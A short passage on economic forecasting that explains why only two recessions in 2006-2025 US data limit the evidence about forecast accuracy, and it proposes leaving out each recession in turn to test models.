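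The number of recessions in the data limits the evidence about them, however many series there are. A thousand American series from 2006 to 2025 cover only the downturns of 2008–09 and 2020, and a model's average error in those two periods is a poor guide to its error in the next downturn if the causes are different. The analyst can at least leave out each recession in turn, for all series at once, and check whether a model fitted to the rest of the data still forecasts more accurately than the alternatives.
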